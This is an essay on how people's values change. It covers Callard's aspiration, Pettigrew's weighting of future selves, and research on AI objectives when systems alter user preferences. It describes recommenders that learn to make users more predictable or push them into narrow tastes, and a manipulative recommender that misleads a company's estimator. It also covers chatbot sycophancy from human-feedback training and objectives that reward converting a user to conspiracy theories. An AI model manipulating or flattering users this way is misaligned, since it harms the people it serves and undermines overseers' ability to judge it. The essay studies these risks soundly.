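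Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, contrasts aspiration with what she calls self-cultivation. A self-cultivator acquires habits or skills that serve the values she already has, whereas an aspirant acquires new values. Mental cultivation in Mill's sense includes both. Callard argues that acquiring new values can be a person's own work rather than something that merely happens to her.

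This distinguishes the lessons from the conditioning. A poetry teacher can read a line aloud and point out where the stress falls, but the pupil has to do the listening, and her growing sense of how the poem works guides what she tries next. The conditioning would work whether or not she understood anything. Elster's approval of people who plan their own characters does not account for this difference, since someone could plan to have herself conditioned. Callard considers both whether the person wanted to change and how she gets from the old taste to the new one.

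Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants have no desire to engage in their pursuits, only an intellectual respect for them. That seems an odd way to come to love music, since many people take a class because they already enjoy a few pieces and want more. A student who feels only respect may have picked it up from people who told her that educated people listen to symphonies, and she will have more trouble telling whether she is learning to hear something in the music or just to say the right things about it.

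The difficulty is worse if the person who supplies the aspiration also profits from it. Suppose a wine merchant holds free evenings at which guests learn that people of taste drink Burgundy. One guest becomes ashamed of the cheap wine she has always enjoyed. She knows she can't yet taste what is special about Burgundy, so she studies hard for two years and comes to love the expensive bottles the merchant sells. The change is largely her own work, and she fits Callard's description of an aspirant about as well as the music student.

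We cannot disqualify her aspiration just because someone else gave it to her. Almost everyone who loves poetry first heard of it from a parent or teacher, and Mill learned from his father that he ought to care about mankind. The merchant is at fault because he does not mention his interest in the outcome, relies on shame, and gives his guests no easy way to find out that Burgundy is not worth the trouble. If he explained his profit margins and served a cheap wine blind alongside the others, he would be much closer to a teacher. Someone who looked only at how hard the guest had worked would miss these facts about the merchant's conduct.

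Callard writes of progress, which suggests that the new value has to be worth acquiring. If so, the guest has made progress only if Burgundy deserves the attention she gives it, and her effort does not establish that. A person's own work is a good reason to call a change hers, but a provider paid for every aspiration that people fulfilled would earn the most by instilling aspirations that were easy to fulfil.

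### How much weight the later self should get

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, became interested in changing values because he had spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen some friends come to value time with their children above time with friends, and knew the same might happen to him. His solution, which he summarizes in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values and weigh those values together, as a committee might, instead of deciding which self is right.

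In the opening example, let *w* be the weight on the woman's later self and 1 − *w* the weight on her earlier self. Using each self's ratings of both ten-year courses, the weighted sums are:

entertainment = 50(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 50 − 20*w*

lessons = 7(1 − *w*) + 76*w* = 7 + 69*w*

The two are equal when 89*w* = 43, so the lessons are worth taking if the later self has a weight above 43/89, or about 0.48, which an even split just exceeds.

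But this counts the later self's opinion of a life in which she would never exist. If the woman stays with entertainment, her tastes do not change, and every self in the collective rates that course at 50. Pettigrew's description of the collective suggests counting only the selves who make up the person on each course. The lessons then rate higher only if 7 + 69*w* exceeds 50, so the weight must be above 43/69, or about 0.62, and an even split is no longer enough. The threshold rises only because this method leaves out the later self's lower opinion of entertainment, which Bykvist would also leave out.

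The threshold also depends on the scale. Pettigrew considers several ways to make two selves' ratings comparable, including a zero-one rule, which sets each self's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1. Under this rule, if the two courses are the only outcomes and both selves rate both, the threshold is one half, however strongly either self feels.

Pettigrew's character Aneri is choosing between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. Conservation work suits her better now, but police work would probably teach her to value conformity, and would then suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. Suppose that conservation would be worth 60 by her present values, while police work would be worth 20 by her present values and 61 by her later ones. If she counted only the self who would be doing the job, she would join the police for one extra point. On the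 weighted sum, police work comes to 20 + 41*w*, which exceeds 60 only if *w*, the weight on her later self, is above 40/41, or nearly 98 per cent. So if she gives her present self any appreciable weight, she will not change her values for a trivial gain.

Choosing the weight is harder. We could weight each self by how long she lasts. The later self lives for nine of the ten years, so she gets a weight of 0.9, and the lessons come out ahead by 69.1 to 50. But a provider could then increase the weight of the self who favors its product by making the change earlier and more permanent, and thorough conditioning would get as much weight as a good education.

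Another possibility, which Parfit defended and Pettigrew examines, is to care less about a future self who has less in common with the present one. If a woman is deciding whether to learn to read poems, a later self who still enjoyed her comedies would have more influence over the decision than one who had lost interest in her old life. This favours adding to a person's interests, which is close to what Mill meant by cultivation, over replacing them entirely. It also favours advertisers who change people's tastes too slowly for them to notice, and it counts against a sudden conversion, even one that may have been the best thing that ever happened to someone.

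A further question is whether people should give weight to what their past selves wanted. In Pettigrew's example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. On the same day, she is invited to join a band and offered a university place. Unlike Parfit's poet, she no longer values what she used to want, so it is easier to say that she can ignore her old desire. Pettigrew also discusses whether people owe something to earlier selves whose sacrifices benefited them. If they do, a woman who loves poetry because she once sat through a dull year might owe it to that earlier self to watch a comedy occasionally.

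The woman could decide for herself how much weight to give her later self's judgment. This respects her authority over her own life, but her present values would then determine how much her later values count. She might reasonably give her later self more than half the weight because she expects to become a better judge, or less than half because she distrusts the teacher. A school could estimate the weight from her choices if it only wanted to predict whether she would enrol, but those choices would not show whether she had given her later self too little weight.

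### People who choose their outlook

Economists have treated this weight as a fact about people's psychology. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. When they evaluate a future outcome, they give some weight to their current worldview and some to the one they expect to have. The more they have of a trait called mindset flexibility, the more weight they give to the worldview they expect to have.

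Two women with identical ratings could therefore make opposite choices about the lessons. Suppose an inflexible woman gives her anticipated outlook a weight of 0.3 and a flexible woman gives hers 0.7. Both would value ten years of entertainment at 50, because it would not change their outlook. The inflexible woman would value the lessons at 7 + (69 × 0.3) = 27.7 and refuse them, while the flexible woman would value them at 7 + (69 × 0.7) = 55.3 and enrol.

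An economist who measured welfare by the two women's choices would have to say that the lessons benefit the flexible woman and would harm the inflexible one. Yet both would find the year equally dull and enjoy the poems equally afterwards. They differ only in how much weight each gives her future outlook beforehand. It seems more natural to say that the inflexible woman is missing something she would enjoy, or that the flexible woman is too ready to give up her present values. But the economist can't say either without a view about the right amount of flexibility, which the women's choices do not reveal.

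If people choose their outlook, cultivation also looks less necessary. If the woman could adopt a worldview in which light entertainment was worth 8 a year, she would have 80 points without any lessons, and nobody would need to condition her. People probably do something like this when they make the best of a dull job. That is sometimes wise, but someone who could do it at will would have no reason, on this measure, to learn anything difficult.

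Other people could try to change a person's mindset flexibility. A good school might increase it by introducing pupils to lives they had never considered, which would help them take their future interests seriously. A salesman would also like his customers to be more flexible, because it is easier to sell a new outlook to people who give little weight to their present values.

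## AI objectives compared when the system changes the user's preferences, from 2019

A machine scored on people's satisfaction can raise its score by serving them better or by making them easier to satisfy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are typically designed to maximize clicks. Russell argued that the way to do this is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people things they like to click on, because predictable users click on more of what they are shown. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

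Suppose a reader with mixed interests clicks on 20 of every 100 items, while a reader absorbed in one political quarrel clicks on 50. Turning the first reader into the second takes 1,000 items about the quarrel, and he clicks on only 100 of them, where he would have clicked on 200 of the usual mixture. Once he has changed, the algorithm makes up the lost 100 clicks within 334 items, and after that it gains 30 extra clicks per 100 items. Training by trial and error keeps whatever raises total clicks, so this can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

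A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum quoted Russell's passage in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* and called the claim "pretty bold and surprising". The incentive follows from simple arithmetic, but real systems might not find such a strategy, and people might not be so easy to change.

### Simulated users of a recommender

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice. They proposed that companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They were mainly worried about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that can maximize engagement over many steps. A "myopic" recommender, by contrast, tries only to satisfy the user's current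 desires.

A company can see what people click on but not what they prefer. The researchers therefore represented a person's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*, and took the item's value to her to be their product, *u* · *x*. They assumed that, among equally common items, she picks each with a probability proportional to

*e*^(*β* × *u* · *x*)

where a larger *β* means that she picks her favourites more consistently. They then trained a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, so that it estimated the preferences that would make each next choice likely. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it pick a list of items for a simulated user, drew a choice from the network's predictions, added that choice to her history, and repeated the process.

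To check the forecasts, they needed users whose true preferences they knew, so they simulated the users too. They adapted the rules from Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, so that users tended to move towards preferences that suited what they expected to see. The simulated users chose more consistently when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to serve at those times. The data consisted of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each.

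The long-horizon recommender drove users who had started with similar tastes into a narrow range of tastes, and the myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Users who were shown random items instead kept more varied tastes, which drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers called these shifts "natural" and used them to approximate how tastes would change without a recommender. They scored each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they started with, and the preferences they would have developed naturally.

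| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender got nearly a third more engagement than the myopic one, but the content it showed users had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Training on all three scores fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might consider a substantial loss.

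The third recommender was bound to do well on the sum because the researchers had trained it to maximize that sum. Training a recommender on the network's estimates tests the method better, since a company may have no other information about its users' preferences. The recommender trained this way had a true sum of 15.52, nearly as high as the third recommender's. The network was less reliable at judging the recommender that manipulated people. It estimated that recommender's scores under users' initial and natural preferences as 1.28 and 2.05, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company that looked only at the estimates would have thought that users mildly welcomed the manipulative recommender.

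Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender would score higher by changing its users, and they acknowledge that real users have more complicated preferences. Their experiment therefore shows that a recommender can learn to do what Russell described, but not how often this happens.

The method also leaves little room for cultivation. It would penalize a music service that gradually led its listeners from pop songs to string quartets, because the service would move them away from both their initial and their natural preferences. The researchers accept that their method will penalize some harmless changes. They wanted to use the preferences of someone who could take in all the available content unaided, but used random items as an approximation. The approximation is poor for anything that takes skill, because lessons build on one another. For example, someone who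 read random pages from a library would probably never learn to enjoy poems.

### A decision process in which the judge changes

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues asked what a system should maximize if its designers knew exactly how it would change people. Their paper, which is the source of the terms "real-time reward" and "initial reward" used in the example of the ten years' leisure, starts from a standard model called a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

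Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds a set of "cognitive states", written *θ*. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how a person rates a step, such as her tastes, beliefs or mood. Each one has its own reward function, *R*_*θ*, and the system's actions can change it. If the world is in state *s* and the system takes action *a*, then

*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

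gives the probability that the world moves to *s*′ while the person moves to *θ*′. A poetry lesson, for example, uses up an afternoon and may also change what the pupil thinks of poems.

The person can now score the same step differently in different cognitive states, and the model does not specify which score to use. A single reward function that includes her state of mind as one more fact about the world would not solve this. Somebody would still have to decide whether to rate a step by her state of mind before, during or after it, and the most obvious choice would amount to real-time reward.

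A policy is optimal with respect to *θ* if it gets the highest expected total reward when *R*_*θ* scores every step. Carroll and colleagues call a decision "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. The woman's ten years are an example, because her earlier self would choose entertainment and her later self would choose the lessons.

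In the main example, Bob's AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the system shows them to him, and returns to his natural state if it does nothing.

| | Score for showing conspiracy theories | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

Over three steps, a system that always shows Bob conspiracy theories gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, while one that does nothing gets 30. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so converting Bob yields more reward only if there are at least three steps. By his original standards, three steps of conspiracy theories have a total reward of −300.

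A defender of real-time reward could answer that if the scores are right, Bob is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes welfare adds up over time and that both versions of Bob score on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. The defender could also suggest that Bob should object more strongly the longer he would stay converted, so that converting him never raises the total reward. But if Bob in his natural state may adjust his scores to get the result he wants, so may Bob the conspiracy theorist, and neither would have a reason to stop making his scores more extreme.

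### When changing people pays

Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system influences someone by comparing each policy with an inaction baseline, which is how the person's standards would have developed had the system done nothing. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of the different paths her standards could take from this baseline. An objective creates an incentive to influence her if every optimal policy does so. This definition counts influence that occurs as a side effect, so a system can have the incentive even if nothing in its training refers to her preferences.

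They prove a theorem about real-time reward in a simplified setting without chance, where a person has two possible cognitive states and one particular action moves her irreversibly from the first to the second. Let *a* be the best average score per step available without changing her, and *b* the average that some policy achieves after the change. If *b* is greater than *a*, every optimal policy changes her when the horizon is long enough, because any score lost in changing her is lost only once, while the gain of *b* − *a* recurs at every step.

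For the woman, *a* is 5 and *b* is 8. Over *n* years, the lessons pay if

−2 + 8(*n* − 1) > 5*n*

which is true from the fourth year onwards. No one-off cost is large enough to prevent this in the long run. If she rated the year of lessons at −200, a system maximizing real-time reward would still give them to her if she had 70 years ahead of her.

The theorem holds regardless of why *b* is larger. Her later scores might be higher because she has more to enjoy, or because she rates the same things more generously. In another of the paper's examples, a person initially rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points of real-time reward, while a system that influences her at every step but the last earns 185, even though she prefers inaction by 5 points in both states.

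Shorter horizons, the apparent remedy, have their own problems. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube successfully tried longer horizons partly for this reason. They note that the same change could also reward fostering addiction, which takes longer to produce gains.

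It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. A recommender might make what looks like a one-step decision, always picking the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. Each time the company retrains it on the results of its own recommendations, its predictions reflect more of the current video's effect on what the user watches afterwards. If the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning.

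### Eight objectives and one decision

The length of the horizon does not solve the problem, so Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose standards they use. Their formulas apply to the woman with ten years of leisure if we imagine an AI system deciding whether to steer her towards the lessons. We assume that the lessons and entertainment are her only options, and that she will stay with entertainment if the system does nothing.

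Let *r*(*θ*, *t*) be the score that someone in cognitive state *θ* gives to what happens at step *t*. The user starts in state *θ*₀, is in *θ*ₜ at step *t*, and ends in *θ*ₙ. *N*ₜ(*θ*) is the probability that she would be in state *θ* at step *t* if the system did nothing, and *θ*ₚ is a state the designers have chosen as the right one for judging outcomes. Each sum runs over all ten years, and when chance is involved, the system maximizes the expected value.

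| Objective | What the system maximizes | Entertainment | Lessons and poetry | Preferred course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ *r*(*θ*ₜ, *t*) | 50 | 70 | Lessons |
| Final reward | Σ *r*(*θ*ₙ, *t*) | 50 | 76 | Lessons |
| Initial reward | Σ *r*(*θ*₀, *t*) | 50 | 7 | Entertainment |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ *N*ₜ(*θ*) × *r*(*θ*, *t*), summed over every *θ* as well | 50 | 7 | Entertainment |
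| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*(*θ*ₜ, *t*), using only policies that leave her standards to develop as they would have anyway | 50 | Not allowed | Entertainment |
| Myopic reward | *r*(*θ*ₜ, *t*) for the present step alone | 5 | −2 | Entertainment |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*(*θ*ₚ, *t*) | 50 by the earlier self, 30 by the later | 7 by the earlier self, 76 by the later | Depends on *θ*ₚ |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every *θ* must score the policy at least as high as inaction | 50 and 30 | 7 and 76 | Entertainment |

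**Final reward** is appealing because people often understand an experience better once it is over. But it also gives a system the most freedom to change people, because it ignores the objections they had at the start. Even a system that acted on Bob only once would gain by converting him, since he would afterwards rate that step 100.

Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward. People read two answers and pick the one they prefer, which may be the one that flatters them or hides its faults. If each reply counts as one step, the same training looks more like myopic reward. They cite sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, as the kind of influence they would expect from their model. Sycophancy does fit the model. But most people already liked flattery, so it is better evidence that systems exploit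 existing tastes than that they create new ones.

Under **initial reward**, a system gains nothing from a person's later approval, but it can still have reason to influence what that person wants. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will bring him back if he drifts away from them. Asking him again every year may not help, because he will give the same answer if the system has kept his preferences the same. Initial reward can also lead a system to change people in ways they themselves consider worse. In the paper's version of Parfit's poet, the system urges him to write because that is his ambition, and he then rates every step of a poet's life at −10.

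**Natural shifts reward** was meant to let people's standards develop as they would have without the system, rather than keep them fixed. For the woman, it gives the same answer as initial reward because her tastes would have stayed the same. Suppose instead that, from the second year on, there is a probability *q* that she would have come to love poetry by herself. Then entertainment scores 50 − 18*q* and the lessons score 7 + 63*q*, so the lessons win only if *q* is above 43/81, or about 53 per cent. The system would therefore give lessons to people who would probably have acquired the taste anyway, but not to people who never would.

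**Constrained real-time reward** rules out the lessons, whatever their benefits, because they would change her preferences. A school that followed this objective could not educate its pupils. **Myopic reward** forbids nothing, but the system would face the same choice between 5 and −2 every January and never enrol her. If she already loved poetry, the same system would recommend poems.

**Privileged reward** works well if the designers pick the right judge. The judge doesn't have to be anyone the woman could become. The paper counts coherent extrapolated volition, which appeals to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, as a form of privileged reward. If the designers were choosing between her two actual selves, they would have to settle the original dispute before using the objective.

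**ParetoUD** has two conditions. The policy must be "unambiguously desirable", meaning that it scores at least as high as inaction in every cognitive state the person could reach. It must also be Pareto efficient among such policies, so that no other scores higher in one state without scoring lower in another. Like Harsanyi's safe comparison, this needs no common scale. ParetoUD can recommend some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all her possible selves agree that remaining stuck is worst, so the system may encourage her towards either career. But the woman's earlier self gives the lessons 7 and entertainment 50, so the lessons fail the first condition.

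ParetoUD depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. If the woman had already enrolled, the lessons would be the baseline, and her later self would object to entertainment, which she rates at 30, against 76 for the lessons. The system would leave her in the class. Natural shifts and constrained real-time reward would also switch to favoring the class. These objectives partly protect people from the system, but they also preserve whatever would have happened without it. That may not do much for a child who already spends every evening watching another company's video feed.

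### The same scores for a compulsive feed

The same numbers could apply to a compulsive feed of short videos instead of poetry. She rates her first year with it at −2, because the app constantly interrupts her and she doesn't yet care what is on it. From the second year on, she scrolls for hours a day and rates each year at 8. The comedies she used to enjoy now seem slow, and she gives them only 3. Looking back, her later self would give even the first year a 4. Before she started, she would have rated a year of the established habit at 1.

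Every verdict in the table stays the same. Real-time and final reward favour the feed as they favoured the lessons, and the objectives that keep her away from the feed also keep her away from poetry. With privileged reward, the designers could get the answers most people would want by choosing the later self for poetry and the earlier self for the feed. But the scores are identical, so the designers would have to know already which change was cultivation. Mill's test can't distinguish the two changes either if it relies only on these scores, because her later self has known both pleasures and decidedly prefers the feed.

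Carroll and colleagues make the same argument with Diana in place of Bob. She is lying tired on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so if the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no objective that uses only the structure of the problem can be right about both. Such an objective might have to cover thousands of influences at once, on people's hobbies, politics and holidays, too many for its designers to check by hand.

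The researchers assume for the sake of argument that nudging Diana is right. But in their own assessment, they put a question mark against nudging her and consider leaving her alone more or less acceptable, because a tired person may reasonably want some peace. The argument works equally well with any pair of cases in which someone thinks one change is good and the other bad.

In practice, the scores would differ in many cases. People who scroll compulsively often wish they could stop, and a careful interviewer might find that the woman's years with the feed are worth 4 instead of 8. But the scores are not guaranteed to differ, as the contented heroin user showed, and current methods of learning what people want make the problem worse by mixing their preferences with their moods, biases and temptations.

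Another objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. A fuller description could record that the poetry reader has learned to do something, or that the scroller can't put her phone down. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant and get people to express it in scores. They may be right that a complete list is impossible, but a designer who wanted to tell poetry from the feed would need only some facts besides the ratings and a reason to think they matter.

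### Limits of the model

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective they examined either tends to cause undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Designers have to choose between adding value only where it is unambiguous, which favours inaction, and making contestable judgements about which influences are acceptable. The researchers suspect there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends and pupils in acceptable ways without a theory of what is optimal.

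They assumed that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change them. The difficulty they found arises even with this knowledge, and it would be worse in practice because real systems would have to learn it. They also assumed that there is always an action that amounts to doing nothing. Their tiny examples prove that each objective can go wrong but don't show how often it would.

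The model cannot directly express meta-preferences, which is its most important omission for cultivation. A reward function scores what happens in each state of the world, but it cannot score a change from one reward function to another. The woman might long to become someone who loves poetry and dread becoming someone who can't stop scrolling, but her scores would reflect neither attitude. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people rate such changes could capture autonomy and legitimate influence more clearly.

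Suppose that her earlier self may add *m* points for the change itself. The lessons then satisfy ParetoUD if 7 + *m* is at least 50, which requires an *m* of at least 43. If she gives the feed a negative *m*, it fails, so ParetoUD can now distinguish the lessons from the feed. But she gets 43 points from more than eight years of entertainment, so a mild wish to be better read would not be enough for the lessons to pass. A system that could gain by changing her ratings might also gain by changing *m*, perhaps by persuading her that people who follow the feed are better informed.

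*Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses ParetoUD's excessive caution. It accepts the case for modelling preference change explicitly, but argues that requiring every possible set of preferences to agree makes alignment trivial unless there is also a way to evaluate the changes. The woman's case is an example, since her two selves could agree only on leaving her where she was. The paper proposes treating the way people's evaluations develop as part of what a system should be aligned to. This is a more promising approach to distinguishing the poetry from the feed than another method of adding up the ratings. Designers would still need a standard for judging how an evaluation developed, and if that standard used only the scores at each stage, it would again fail to distinguish the two.

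## Proposals for crediting some changes of preference and not others, from 2004

The woman with ten years of leisure might give the same ratings to the poetry lessons and the compulsive feed. A designer who wants an AI system to offer her the lessons but not the feed therefore needs something besides her ratings. Researchers have proposed using a better-informed judge, limiting how a system may change people, setting standards that don't depend on current tastes, and asking people in advance which changes they want.

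### What people would want if they had grown up further together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an idealized judge in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to LessWrong's summary of the same title, an AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would repeat this prediction for humanity as a whole and look for desires that converge.

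Knowing more and thinking faster are familiar from philosophers' theories of informed desire. Growing up together adds an upbringing, and everyone acquires tastes while growing up, so the judge is already cultivated when she judges. This helps the case for the lessons, because the woman as she is can't enjoy poetry, but a version of her who had spent decades among keen readers probably could, and would recommend learning.

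The difficulty is that the verdict depends on which upbringing the AI assumes. A version of her raised among people who swapped short videos all day might recommend the feed. A designer could specify the upbringing that would make people wisest, but he would have to know what wisdom is before the extrapolation could tell him.

The search for convergence offers some protection. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary on Arbital, describes an AI that acts only to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. If it predicted that 55 people in 100 would want it to encourage poetry, and that the rest would prefer music or gardening or want to be left alone, it would probably do nothing about poetry. It might also predict that 98 in 100 would not want anyone to be stuck with an app they can't stop using. The AI is therefore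 more likely to stop the feed than to offer the lessons. Arbital's conditions also include better self-control, which counts against the feed if the woman wishes she could stop, but makes little difference if she is content.

A system with this objective would gain nothing by making the actual woman love the feed, as long as it extrapolated from her preferences before it met her. But it would make the predictions itself, and nobody could check them against people who had really grown up that way. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, add that the standard is "volitional all the way down", so if idealized humanity approved of deceiving people for their own good, the AI would deceive them.

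### Limits on how a system may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran recognize that AI systems will change people's preferences and try to say which of these changes are acceptable. They represent a person at time *t* by her preferences, *θ*ₜ, and her beliefs, *b*ₜ. Her preferences have four layers: passing wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI system tries to increase an estimate of her true well-being but may use only policies that meet certain requirements.

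One requirement is coherence. If *D*ₜ measures how far the layers of her preferences recommend different actions, then

Σ *γ*ᵗ*D*ₜ ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is the amount of inner conflict the designers will tolerate, and a *γ* below 1 makes distant conflicts count for less. A woman who wants to be a reader but spends her evenings scrolling has a high *D*ₜ. Kanwal and Tran want systems to help people bring their practical goals back into line with their deeper commitments. But *D*ₜ would fall just as far if she stopped wanting to be a reader. The lessons might raise it at first, because she would be sitting in class wishing she were watching a comedy.

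Another requirement is endorsement on reflection, which judges everything that happened by the person's final preferences, *θ*_T, and requires her dissatisfaction to stay below a set limit. The lessons and the feed both pass, as they did under final reward, because she ends up glad of either. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could instead require approval over a longer period, so that the feed would at least fail for someone who regularly regrets scrolling.

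They also limit the amount of influence. Let Δₜ be the distance between the preferences she is expected to have under the system's policy and those she would have under a baseline policy. The limits are

Σ Δₜ ≤ *B* and Δₜ ≤ *δ* at every step

where *B* is a budget for the whole period. Suppose the designers measure her preferences only by her rating of the new activity. The lessons raise her rating of poetry from 1 to 8, a gap of 7 that lasts nine years, so they use up 63 points of the budget. The feed also uses 63. Lessons whose effect wore off after two years would use only 14, so the budget favours teaching that doesn't last. Kanwal and Tran intend *δ* to limit the speed of change, but Δₜ is a distance from the baseline, so even a very gradual education would eventually exceed the limit if it led far enough away.

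The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. An AI poetry teacher would then use almost none of its budget, because a human teacher would have changed the woman in much the same way. Similarly, a feed would pass easily if the baseline were a rival company's feed. Designers will get the answers most people want if they compare the lessons with a tutor and the feed with an evening without a phone, but only because they have already decided which kind of influence is normal.

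The requirement about evidence does more to separate good teaching from bad. A system must not, on average, increase the factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran report finding in earlier research that students' preferences about their education sometimes rested on mistaken folk theories and changed when the mistakes were corrected. A poetry teacher who told his class that intelligent people never enjoy television would violate this requirement, as would a feed that convinced the woman her town was far more dangerous than it is. A feed of accurate clips about volcanoes would meet the requirement, but it might keep her up just as late.

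Finally, when a system is unsure what someone wants, or her preferences conflict or keep changing, it should preserve her ability to shape her own future. Researchers often measure this ability by how strongly a person's actions affect which situations she can reach. This requirement separates the two cases best, because the lessons leave the woman able to read or watch television, whereas compulsive scrolling makes it harder to do anything else. However, it applies only while the system is uncertain. After a year of contented scrolling, the system could be very confident about what she wants, and the requirement would no longer protect her. A system that made people more predictable, as Russell feared, would therefore also free itself from this requirement.

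Kanwal and Tran present their requirements as one possible set, and leave the tolerances, the distance measure and the baseline for later work. They admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. So designers supply most of the standard. The rest depends on the person's final approval and the system's confidence about her, and the system can influence both.

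### A change of mind or a slip

Such limits are useful only if someone can tell what sort of change has occurred. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often people's moral judgements change over a couple of weeks. They asked participants which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight listed features, including number of dependent children, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and drinking habits. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the choices appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognize them.

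The 404 people who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions gave varying answers to the repeated choices 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the choice. They were less consistent when some differences between the patients favoured one patient and some favoured the other. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and elapsed time.

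This instability made people harder to predict. The researchers sorted participants by how consistent their answers were and by how similar their models were from one session to the next. AI models trained on each person's own choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points.

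Misreading the reason for a change is a bigger problem than predicting badly. Suppose two people each see the same pair of patients ten times. One chooses patient A eight times and then patient B twice. The other chooses B on the third and seventh occasions and A every other time. Both have a consistency score of 0.8, although the first may have changed her mind while the second probably slipped. The order of the answers does not settle the matter, because the first person may just have got tired. In the study, people with more consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been saving effort.

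Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why people change, and recommend asking for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, so the percentages are weak evidence about tastes that develop over years. But choices are likely to show at least as little about why tastes change. A system can't tell from the woman's choice of a sonnet over a comedy whether she has begun to hear the metre or is too tired to look for something else. Asking her would help, although someone who scrolls all evening might answer that the feed keeps her well informed because she read that there.

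### An assistant that remembers its user's old values

A cautious system might deal with unreliable choices by averaging them over a long period. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show what this caution could cost. They are researchers at Google DeepMind, and they simulated people whose AI assistants keep a running average of their values. If *V* stands for a person's values and *M* for the assistant's record of them, then

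*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *λ*)*M*ₜ + *λV*ₜ

where *λ* is how fast the assistant updates. Talking to the assistant pulls her back towards the record with strength *α*. Experience pulls her with strength *w* towards *E*, which is the set of values that works best in her present circumstances. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends,

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *V*ₜ + *α*(*M*ₜ − *V*ₜ) + *w*(*E*ₜ − *V*ₜ)

If *E* drifts at a steady speed *v*, she ends up behind it by

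*v*(*α* + *λ*)/(*λw*)

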